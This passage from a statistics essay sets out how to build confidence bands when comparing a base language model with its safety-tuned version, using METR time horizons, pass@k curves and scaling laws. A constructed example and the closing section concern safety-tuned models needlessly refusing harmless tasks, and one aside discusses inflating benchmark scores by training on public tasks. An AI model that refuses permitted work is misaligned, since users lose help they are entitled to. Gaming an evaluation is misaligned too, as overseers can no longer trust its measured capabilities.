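It is also debatable whether MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects should count as clusters. If the developer wants to compare the models on an exam with these subjects in these proportions, the subjects are fixed, and resampling questions within each subject is enough. Questions that share a passage or template still have to be resampled together. If the conclusion is meant to cover subjects outside the exam, the 14 subjects are a small sample and the band has to be much wider.

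In Qiu's results for MATH500, the ordinary intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from one set of problems to the next, but 99% when the mix was fixed. Mandujano Reyes sampled questions in fixed proportions from the 14 subjects, which suits the narrower conclusion. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* also resamples questions within groups defined by subject and difficulty, and keeps all of a model's answers to a question together.

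### Simultaneous bands in practice

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* uses this bootstrap to compare English with other languages. The study concerns companies that let a model handle a customer's request if the model is at least 90% confident, and send the rest to a person. Three commercial systems classified the same 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages. The 51 versions of a request form a cluster, and every resample keeps them together.

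All three systems handled a larger share of requests automatically in English than in any other language. The band confirmed the difference for 44 to 47 of the 50 other languages, depending on the system. In a smaller study with 150 requests, separate 95% intervals flagged 37 languages and the band flagged 23. The critical constant was 3.18, slightly below the 3.29 that Bonferroni requires for 50 comparisons, but it was 3.48 for a measure of how well confidence matches accuracy. A bootstrap constant can be higher than Bonferroni's because Bonferroni's relies on normally distributed errors.

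*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proves that bootstrap intervals for differences in quality between language models have the right simultaneous coverage in large samples, even if a model's quality depends on the prompt.

Comparing two curves has a closer parallel in drug discovery. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, studied pairs of algorithms that rank the same compounds by how likely each compound is to be active against a disease target. Each algorithm's curve shows what share of the active compounds a chemist finds by testing down the list from the top. They simulated such comparisons 10,000 times and put sup-t and Bonferroni bands around the difference between the curves at 25 points.

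They recommend the sup-t band because it best balances coverage and width. They also recommend adding one artificial disagreement in each direction before computing the standard errors. Without this step, intervals at single points covered the true difference too rarely near the top of the list, where the chemist has tested few compounds. Easy prompts on which a base model and its tuned version almost never disagree pose a similar problem, so the same adjustment may help there.

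*Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (Nakakita and Nakatsuma, 2026) simulates experiments on how electricity use responds to a price signal over the following four hours. Separate 95% intervals at nine half-hourly points contained the whole response curve only 63% to 68% of the time. Sup-t constants of 2.74 to 2.77 restored 95% coverage. Bonferroni's constant for nine points is 2.77, so the sup-t band was at most slightly narrower, because the errors at the nine points were nearly independent, unlike those along a fitted line.

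In simulations from *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026), separate intervals contained the whole curve about 92% of the time in a case with 5 points and about 62% of the time in a case with 50. The sup-t bands contained it close to 95% of the time in both cases.

Sup-t bands perform less well when the data are strongly dependent. *Cluster on the Subject, Not the Record* (2026) studies medical data in which one person can contribute many records. Its sup-t band contained the whole curve 88% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for separate intervals. Pohle and colleagues found that sup-t bands also contain the whole curve too rarely when forecast errors are strongly correlated over time, because the estimated standard errors are too small. For such data they recommend the Bonferroni band, which is slightly wider and so partly compensates for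 the small standard errors. A developer with few clusters could also use Bonferroni on a coarse grid of five or ten difficulties, where its constant is still moderate.

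## Task length as difficulty, where the horizontal axis is uncertain

The classical band requires each prompt's position on the horizontal axis to be known. For the long tasks that AI agents now attempt, evaluators often measure difficulty by the time a skilled person needs, and that time is only an estimate. The best-documented data of this kind come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR compares successive models, but a developer who used its tasks to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version would face the same uncertainty about task length.

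### How METR fits the curve

The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They belong to 79 families of similar tasks and take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR times contractors on most of the tasks and records the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that 29% of the tasks have no usable timings, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

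Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve for each model:

log-odds of success = β·(log h − log t)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the length at which it succeeds half the time), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same h and β give the 80% time horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β). Tasks from large families get less weight.

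The confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which extends the resampling of whole clusters. It draws task families at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

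The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks that the model could not do. Only 31 tasks take 8 hours or longer, and people have timed only five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the suite nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. One of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Harder tasks let the suite measure more capable models, but a task that a base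 model and its safety-tuned version both always fail gives no information about the difference between them. The reanalyses below use the 228 tasks.

### How trivial tasks change the far end of the curve

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a reanalysis by Alexander Barry. In one experiment, Barry replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

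This happens because logistic regression heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood, the measure of fit, by 6.9, as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. A few careless mistakes on trivial tasks therefore make the best-fitting curve shallower, lowering predicted success on easy tasks and raising it on the longest ones. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so there is little data at the far end to keep the curve low. Judging by the published horizons, the original curve predicts about 37% success on 30-hour tasks, and the curve without the short failures predicts about 24%.

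Barry also fitted about ten other curves. Some limit success to 99.5% even on the easiest tasks, some have thicker tails, and some assume no formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions for families left out of the fit.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits four models that match METR's data equally well but predict very different future progress, and argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, replied to critics in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). Kwa agrees that a spline would be better than a two-parameter curve, but says there are too few tasks to estimate many more parameters.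 Kwa thinks the data support the long-run growth trend, but not the exact horizon of any one model.

A trend that spans several orders of magnitude can still be clear despite an error of a factor of 1.5. A comparison of a model before and after safety training is easier to distort, because the differences are smaller and the training can itself cause failures on easy tasks. In a constructed example, a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks at eleven lengths, doubling from 1 minute to 17 hours. The base model's success rate follows a logistic curve exactly, with a 50% horizon of 4.3 hours and log-odds that fall by 0.8 with each doubling of task length. The safety-tuned model is identical except that it needlessly refuses 5% of tasks at every length. The table shows the results of fitting a logistic curve to each model separately with unlimited data.

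| Task length | True difference | Difference between the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | −5.0 points | −1.2 points |
| 32 minutes | −4.6 points | −9.6 points |
| 4.3 hours | −2.5 points | −3.1 points |
| 17 hours | −0.8 points | +6.0 points |

With enough tasks, a band centered on the fitted difference would wrongly show that safety training improved performance on the longest tasks, where the training actually did slight harm. Giving each model its own ceiling would remove the error in this case, because the tuned model's true curve is a logistic curve multiplied by 0.95. A developer should also check the raw paired differences on the longest tasks, which don't depend on results from the short ones.

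The middle of the curve can be wrong too. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in log time with a spline that all 26 models in their data share. They found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their spline predicted results on unseen families better than the straight line did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. A developer comparing two such models should not expect the difference between them to change steadily with log time.

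They also found that repeated attempts at a task add less information than independent attempts would. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. This is another reason to average the attempts at each task before comparing the models.

### Errors in the recorded lengths

Barry compared several people's times on the same task and estimated that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. For experts' estimates, the factor is about 4. Averaging four timings would reduce the error, with 80% of the averages within a factor of about 1.65.

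Random errors of this kind flatten a fitted curve. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths include many that someone overestimated, so a model does better on them than it would on tasks that really take that long. At the short end, the opposite happens. If the difference between two models is a straight line in log length, the errors multiply its slope, on average, by

V / (V + U)

where V is the variance of the true log lengths and U is the variance of the errors. For experts' estimates, U is about 1.10 in natural logarithms. If the true lengths are spread evenly over a factor of 10,000, V is 7.07 and the fitted slope keeps 87% of its true value. If they run only from 1 to 16 hours, V is 0.64 and the slope keeps only 37%. A benchmark that contains only long tasks is therefore much more vulnerable, especially since long tasks are the ones that people have rarely timed.

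Kwa reports that adding random noise to the human times had minimal impact on METR's results. This is compatible with Barry, who found no substantial effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. The effect grows as a model's horizon approaches the edge of the suite's range of task lengths.

METR's bootstrap does not correct for the bias that timing errors cause. It draws different tasks each time, but every task keeps its recorded length, so a 3-hour task recorded as 8 hours counts as an 8-hour task in every resample that includes it. The refitted curves are all flattened in the same way, and the interval is centered on the flattened curve. Resampling does capture some of the scatter from these errors.

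*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) is a reanalysis that carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. Systematic errors had larger effects. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and taking them into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the timings were too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

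### Adding noise in order to remove it

Nobody can rerun the analysis with the true lengths, but an analyst can make the recorded ones worse and see what happens. This is the idea behind SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which Barry applied to the horizons:

1. Estimate the variance of the errors. Barry used tasks that several people had completed, and tasks that had both an expert's estimate and human timings.
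2. Add further random errors to the lengths, with λ times the original variance, and refit the curve. Barry did this 200 times for each value of λ.
3. Fit a trend to the results as λ grows, and extend it back to λ = −1. The total error variance is 1 + λ times the original, so at that point it would be zero.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. It also narrowed the range of 50% horizons from four versions of the curve, from about 8.4 to 12 hours down to 6.8 to 7.9 hours, so timing errors may explain part of their disagreement.

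The corrected figures are still very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

The result also depends on the shape of the trend, because the data cover only positive values of λ. Barry used an exponential. For the straight-line difference above, an exponential drawn through the results at λ = 0 and λ = 1 would recover 98% of the true slope when lengths span a factor of 10,000, but only 60% when they run from 1 to 16 hours. Because SIMEX works best where the errors matter least, money would be better spent on timing more of the long tasks than on a more elaborate correction.

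### What timing errors do to a difference

A base model and its safety-tuned version attempt the same tasks, so any error in a task's recorded length is the same for both. If these timing errors are unrelated to which version does better on a task, the expected difference between the versions at recorded length w is the average of d(x), the true difference at true length x, over all tasks with that recorded length.

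If the true curves coincide everywhere, this is an average of zeros, so timing errors cannot create a difference. That remains true if the fitted curves have the wrong shape, because the mistake affects both equally. It may not hold if the developer ran the two versions on different tasks.

If the models really do differ, errors in task length make it harder to tell at which lengths they differ. In another constructed example, safety training lowers scores by 10 points on tasks longer than 4 hours and has no effect on shorter ones. Task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale and extend well beyond both ends of the table.

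| Recorded length | Apparent loss with experts' estimates | Apparent loss with four timings per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.9 points | 0.0 points |
| 2 hours | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 4 hours | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 8 hours | 7.5 points | 9.6 points |
| 16 hours | 9.1 points | 10.0 points |

With enough tasks and only experts' estimates of their length, a band could certify a loss at 2 hours that is real for tasks experts put at 2 hours but not for tasks that actually take 2 hours. The loss arises because a quarter of the tasks put at 2 hours actually take more than 4. A developer who has not corrected for timing errors should therefore state the certified region in terms of recorded lengths.

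An error that affects all lengths equally only shifts the labels on the axis. If the contractors were slower than the people a reader has in mind, the same loss would begin at a smaller number of hours. With an error of the size ErnestScribbler considers, a loss certified above 2 hours could really begin anywhere between about 0.9 and 4.6 hours.

### The same tasks for both models

METR bootstraps each model separately, which suits a chart of individual horizons. Checking whether the resulting intervals overlap is a poor way to compare two models. If both estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart. A direct test of the difference requires a gap of 2.77 standard errors if the estimates are independent, and only 1.24 if their correlation is 0.8, as it might be when the same tasks are hard for both models.

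When METR moved to new evaluation software, it tested five models under both the old and new systems. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 9.2 minutes under the old system (interval 4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 minutes under the new one (interval 2.8 to 12.4). For OpenAI's o3, the horizons were 94 and 78 minutes, and the intervals again overlapped almost completely. But when METR compared the scores task by task with a paired t-test, both models did significantly better under the old system. The test concerns average success, not horizons, and it may overstate the evidence because an ordinary t-test does not account for task families. Still, the comparison is close in form to one between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

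The developer can build a band for the difference by adapting the sup-t bootstrap used for exam questions. Each bootstrap sample draws families and then tasks within them, using the same draw for both models. The developer draws attempts separately for each model because they are separate runs. Kwa notes that METR's error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" than those for single models because models' results are correlated.

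Accounting for timing errors takes more work. Drawing new lengths around the recorded ones in each resample would add a second round of errors and flatten the curves further. The developer would instead have to repeat the SIMEX correction inside every resample, giving both models the same altered lengths each time. With two models, five values of λ, 200 altered datasets per value and 2,000 resamples, this requires 4 million logistic fits, compared with about 300,000 in METR's usual analysis.

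Resampling can't make up for a lack of long tasks. If the paired differences in success rate on the 31 longest tasks had a standard deviation of 0.3, even a pointwise 95% interval for their average would extend 10.6 percentage points on either side. Family effects and simultaneous coverage would widen it further.

With so few tasks, a model's familiarity with some of them can also distort the result. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) objects that only 14 tasks were in the 1-to-4-hour range, which contained the horizons of the best 2025 models, and that the topics of these tasks were public. A developer could therefore improve its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. One commenter replied that the exponential trend rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets.

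Barry removed the public tasks to test their effect, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. Tasks that leaked into the base model's training data raise the scores of both versions, so much of their effect cancels in the difference. Leaks into the fine-tuning data help only the tuned version, but the developer can search that data before running the comparison.

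## Sample count and model size as the horizontal axis

Two other common horizontal axes are the number of answers sampled from a model and the size of the model. The classical band fails on both because neither axis provides enough independent observations.

### At least one right answer in k attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers to a question is correct. It is most useful in mathematics and programming, where software can check every answer and discard the wrong ones. To estimate it, an evaluator samples n answers, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones and calculates

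1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the probability that k answers drawn at random from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 49% here and is too low on average. The evaluator then averages the pass@k estimates over all questions.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers during training and rewards the correct ones. The tuned models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded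 that the training made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, but left them unable to find some others. Safety training raises the same question of whether a model that fails more often has lost an ability or only uses it less often.

The detailed results from Yue and colleagues are mixed. On 821 olympiad-level problems kept out of training, one training run raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. However, when they compared six training algorithms, three of the tuned models scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 on the same problems, and all six did on MATH500.

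Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report gains at large k. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model and finished the round with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five base models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, increasing in 14 of the 15 cases and staying the same in the other. Reinforcement learning without the curriculum lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, with individual changes ranging from −18.2 to +24.4 points.

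The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k, and the curriculum includes some such solutions.

### What 30 problems can show

Both papers use AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. At k = n, the largest k, each problem counts as 1 if any answer was correct and 0 if none was, so one problem moves the curve by 3.3 percentage points.

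Yue and colleagues list the AIME problems that one model solved at least once before and after tuning. The base model solved 23 and the tuned model 19, all of them among the base model's 23. This is a loss of 13.3 points, but only four problems changed. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would be in the same direction one time in eight. Even at a single k chosen in advance, a significant result at the 5% level would require at least six problems to change, all in the same direction, which is a difference of 20 points.

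A somewhat larger set doesn't help much. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a gain of 10 points on 50 hard problems, with an interval from 0 to 20. It also found that further training raised the share of correct first attempts on these problems from 11.4% to 13.8%, while the number of problems solved fell from 27 to 26. This fits Yue and colleagues' interpretation, but a change of one problem is no evidence of a loss.

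Comparisons on several hundred problems can be more conclusive. With the Bonferroni constant for nine values of k, which is 2.77, the 5.2-point loss on the 821 olympiad problems would be significant if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 29% of them, which is likely for such closely related models. Cai and colleagues' largest gain on MATH500, 14.4 points for a LLaMA model, would be significant however many problems the models disagreed on. Some tuned models therefore probably fall behind their base at large k, and others probably stay ahead.

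Lucky guesses are also a problem at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would solve 23% of the problems at k = 256. Yue and colleagues removed the problems whose answers a model could guess without reasoning and saw a similar pattern in the remaining 18.

### Why values of k are not observations

When a curve is plotted for every k from 1 to 256, all 256 points come from the same answers to the same questions, so one more correct answer can raise the estimate at every k. If an evaluator fitted a line to these points and used the classical formula for standard errors, plotting all 256 values instead of nine would make the standard errors about five times smaller without any new answers.

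Questions are the independent units. For question i, let dᵢ(k) be the tuned model's estimated pass@k minus the base model's. The estimated difference curve is the average of dᵢ(k) over all questions, which doesn't require fitting a line. The evaluator can build a sup-t band with the bootstrap used for exam questions, treating each question as a cluster and keeping both models' answers to it together. This also accounts for the randomness of the answers, because each question has its own sample of answers.

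*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a different bootstrap, which keeps the problems fixed and redraws 64 attempts at each one from its observed success rate. The study finds that reinforcement learning expanded the set of solved problems in one category of tasks. Its intervals account for random variation in the attempts but not in the choice of problems. They also treat a problem with no successes in 64 attempts as impossible, although its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 4.6%.

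To show that the two models' curves cross, a single confidence band for their difference must have its lower limit above zero at some k and its upper limit below zero at some larger k. If the band contains the true difference at every k, the tuned model is then ahead at the smaller value and behind at the larger one. A crossing in the plotted curves isn't enough, because noise alone can produce it. A significant loss at large k isn't enough either, because the tuned model might be worse at every k.

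### Which crossings hold up

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) builds this band to compare models tuned on reasoning problems with their base models, so it is a closer precedent for comparing a safety-tuned model with its base than the comparison of languages described earlier. Yang multiplies each question's deviation from the average curve by a random normal number instead of resampling questions. Using the same number for a question at every k preserves the correlation along the curve, and the method gives the same kind of critical constant.

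Yang first tested nine public models, allowing between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Four came from Yue and colleagues' study, although Yang used a different mix of problems. All four models' estimated curves crossed those of their base models, at values of k between 25 and 74. Yang could certify only one of these crossings using the band. The band's upper limit fell less than 0.1 points below zero, and the crossing could no longer be certified after correction for the number of models tested.

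The next table shows results for two tuned models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR and ProRL, and two with 7 billion, AceReason and Skywork. The "old" problems include some from DeepScaleR's training data, and the "new" problems include none.

| Tuned model | Token limit | Problems | Difference at k = 1 | At the largest k | Crossing certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8,000 | 1,000 old | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | No |
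| DeepScaleR | 16,000 | 1,000 old | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | No |
| DeepScaleR | 32,000 | 1,000 old | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Yes |
| DeepScaleR | 32,000 | 1,060 new | +7.6 | −2.0 (k = 128) | Yes |
| ProRL | 32,000 | 1,060 new | +11.4 | −2.1 (k = 128) | Yes |
| AceReason | 32,000 | 1,060 new | +5.3 | +0.8 (k = 128) | No |
| Skywork | 32,000 | 1,060 new | +3.7 | −0.1 (k = 128) | No |

The band also gives a range for the k at which the tuned model first falls behind the base model. For DeepScaleR on the new problems, the estimated curves cross at k = 22, but the crossing could be anywhere from k = 11 to k = 61.

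DeepScaleR's results depend heavily on the token limit, because an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's were cut off. At 32,000 tokens, 5.6% and 0.4% were. The 8,000-token limit made the base model look worse than it was and hid the crossing. A safety-tuned model that gives shorter answers than its base would get the same artificial advantage.

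Unfinished answers may also have affected Cai and colleagues' results. One of their base models, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, solved only 15% of MATH500 on the first attempt. In Yang's tests with 32,000 tokens, a DeepSeek model less than a fifth of that size solved 60% of the new competition problems. If many of the larger model's answers were cut off, part of its improvement could come from learning to finish sooner.

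The lack of a certified crossing is weak evidence that the curves do not cross. Yang simulated the 16,000-token test of ProRL, which used 1,000 problems and 256 answers per problem from each model. If the true curves crossed as the fitted model implied, the band would certify the crossing only 14% of the time. Even a test for only a loss at some k would need about 8,000 problems to detect the loss 80% of the time.

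Adding new problems improves the chance of detecting a difference more than collecting extra answers to the old ones. With a total of about a million answers, Yang calculates an 88% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss at 16,000 tokens from 4,000 problems with 128 answers per problem from each model, compared with 49% from 1,000 problems with 512 answers. As in the 1,000-prompt example, extra answers don't reduce the variation between problems.

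Those differences can be extreme. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the tuned model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Yang attributes the losses at large k to 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, on which the tuned model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. That is only about 20 or 30 problems in a thousand, so the estimate at the right-hand end of the curve depends on very few problems.

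Which model comes out ahead can also depend on how far the axis extends. In a separate experiment, Yang trained several models from one base and measured them up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 problems. All four models trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base at around k = 200 and stayed behind. A model fine-tuned on worked examples stayed ahead throughout.

A developer with only 256 answers per problem could not have predicted this reliably. A problem with no successes in 256 attempts might have a success rate of 0.1%, which would give a 98% chance of at least one success in 4,096 attempts. If the rate were 0.001%, the chance would be 4%. The data barely distinguish between these rates, so the band should end at the largest k the evaluator sampled.

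### Three LLaMA pairs and six BLOOM pairs

When model size is the horizontal axis, each observation is a pair of trained models, and there are usually very few pairs. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' 2024 study has three LLaMA-2 pairs, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six BLOOM pairs, ranging from 0.56 to 176 billion.

Zhou and colleagues plotted avoidance and wrong answers against the logarithm of training compute, with separate trends for base and tuned models. Larger base models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones, because avoidance fell by more than accuracy rose. The base group includes early GPT models that have no tuned counterpart in the analysis, so the gap between the two trends partly reflects which model families are in each group. Taking the difference between each tuned model and its own base model avoids this problem.

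Suppose an evaluator fits a straight line to the average paired difference at each size, with log size on the horizontal axis. The line has two coefficients, which leaves one degree of freedom for LLaMA and four for BLOOM. The formula for the blood pressure band gives the constants in the table. The table's last column is for pairs that scatter around the line with an estimated standard deviation of 1 point.

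| Pairs | Degrees of freedom | Pointwise 95% constant | Constant for a 95% band | Half-width at the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 LLaMA-2 | 1 | 12.71 | 19.97 | 19.5 points |
| 6 BLOOM | 4 | 2.78 | 3.73 | 3.4 points |
| 12 LLaMA-2 (hypothetical: 4 per size) | 10 | 2.23 | 2.86 | 1.4 points |

With three pairs, the estimate of the scatter depends on how far the middle pair lies from a line through the other two. That distance can be tiny by chance, so the constant must be very large. Restricting the band to sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers the constant only to about 19.2. The two families had different kinds of tuning, so there is little reason to expect equal scatter, but assuming it would give five degrees of freedom and a constant of 3.40.

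### Why more prompts do not help

The scatter around the line mostly measures how much trained pairs differ from one another. Two developers could tune the same base model with the same method and get different results because they used different random seeds, example orders or training settings. If the true relation with log size is curved, that also adds to the scatter.

In a constructed example, training variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the paired differences on individual prompts have a variance of 0.16. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error adds a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, for a total of about 2.4. With 100,000 prompts, the total falls only to about 2.0, because the training variation remains. The number of pairs is still three, so the constant remains 19.97.

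The scatter can leave out some of the error from the prompts. All the model pairs answer the same questions, so an unrepresentative benchmark can shift every difference in the same direction and still leave the points close to a line.

More trained pairs would reduce the uncertainty, as the hypothetical row shows. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute than training new base models, but it measures only the variation from fine-tuning. The four fine-tuned models at each size would also share a base model, so they would form a cluster, and the constant of 2.86 would be too small.

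The few pairs that exist can support a narrower conclusion. An evaluator can compare each tuned model with its base across the prompts and apply the Bonferroni correction, with a constant of 2.39 for three pairs or 2.64 for six if there are many independent prompts. A significant result would show that a particular tuned model, such as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, scores lower than its base, but not how the same tuning method affects other models of that size.

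In the largest BLOOM pair, Zhou and colleagues compressed the numbers in the 176-billion-parameter tuned model to fit it on their hardware, but did not compress the base model. The difference between the two therefore mixes the effects of tuning and compression. Because the other five BLOOM models are much smaller, this pair has about 85% of the weight in the fitted value at its own size.

### Comparing fitted scaling curves

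Developers who train many models can fit a scaling law instead of a straight line. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its size, data or training compute grows. It usually combines a power-law term that shrinks as scale grows with a constant for the error that remains however large the model gets.

*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) uses scaling laws to compare CLIP and MaMMUT, two designs for models that connect images with text. CLIP had lower error at small scales and MaMMUT at large ones, with the fitted curves crossing between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ gigaflops (billions of arithmetic operations) of training compute. This pattern held across three datasets and several tasks.

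Their 95% intervals are pointwise. At 2.14 × 10¹² gigaflops, a scale outside their measurements, they predict 79.6% accuracy for CLIP on a standard image test (78.8% to 80.4%) and 81.6% for MaMMUT (81.1% to 82.1%). If the two fits are independent, MaMMUT's lead is about 4.2 standard errors. Each curve has four parameters, so the large-sample Scheffé constant for the difference is 3.94, and a simultaneous band would narrowly exclude zero at this scale. One outside result supports the CLIP curve, since an earlier model trained at about this scale reached 79.2%.

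These intervals assume that the formula is right and that the data determine its parameters fairly well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that the second assumption can fail badly. On artificial data, they found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the scale of the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given prediction error differed by a factor of 74.6.

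They then examined four sets of real training runs and searched each for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard fitting procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, the curves' estimates of the required compute differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this range arises because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. The ranges are not confidence intervals, since a small fitting error does not correspond to a 95% probability. But they show that a good fit to the data may be weak evidence about much larger models. An interval calculated around one fitted curve, like those for CLIP and MaMMUT, can exclude very different curves that fit almost as well.

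Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, reached a similar conclusion by repeating the experiment. They fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 training runs at each of four sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because the estimates of the error remaining at unlimited scale varied.

They also compared two ways of arranging the layers of a language model, known as pre-norm and post-norm. Pre-norm was better over the sizes they tested, which went up to 134 million parameters. Whether it stays better at larger sizes depends on the formula used to fit the curves. If the formula gives each design its own remaining error, the curves eventually cross and post-norm becomes better, but if both designs share the same remaining error, pre-norm stays ahead.

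Small models can also violate the classical band's assumption of equal scatter at every size. Lourie and colleagues found that only 7.9% of the training settings they tried came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Results are therefore likely to scatter more among small models unless the developer tuned the settings thoroughly.

### No certification beyond the observed sizes

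A certified region should extend only from the smallest model the evaluator tested to the largest. The band formula still produces limits outside that range, and they can be misleadingly narrow. For the BLOOM pairs with 1 point of scatter, the half-width grows only from 3.4 points at 176 billion parameters to 5.2 at ten times that size. The extra width allows for error in the slope of the line, but not for curvature in the true relation.

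The same caution applies to large gaps between model sizes. BLOOM has no base and fine-tuned pair between 7 and 176 billion parameters, so a claim about a 50-billion-parameter model would depend almost entirely on assuming a straight line. A developer who needs to know what safety training will do to a larger model can publish forecasts from several plausible formulas, but should label them as forecasts until a pair of that size can be tested.

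## Refusal rates on benign, dual-use and malicious requests

A refusal curve shows how the probability that a model refuses a request varies with how harmful the request is. Ideally, it stays near zero for harmless requests and rises to nearly one for requests that plainly seek help with a serious crime. Unlike higher accuracy, which is always an improvement, a higher refusal rate after safety training is good for harmful requests but bad for harmless ones. The average refusal rate can therefore hide an increase in refusals of harmless requests.

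Zhou and colleagues measured models' avoidance of hard but harmless questions, which is separate from refusing harmful requests. Studies of refusal usually sort requests into two or three categories, and few compare a model with the checkpoint it came from.

### Two kinds of safety training

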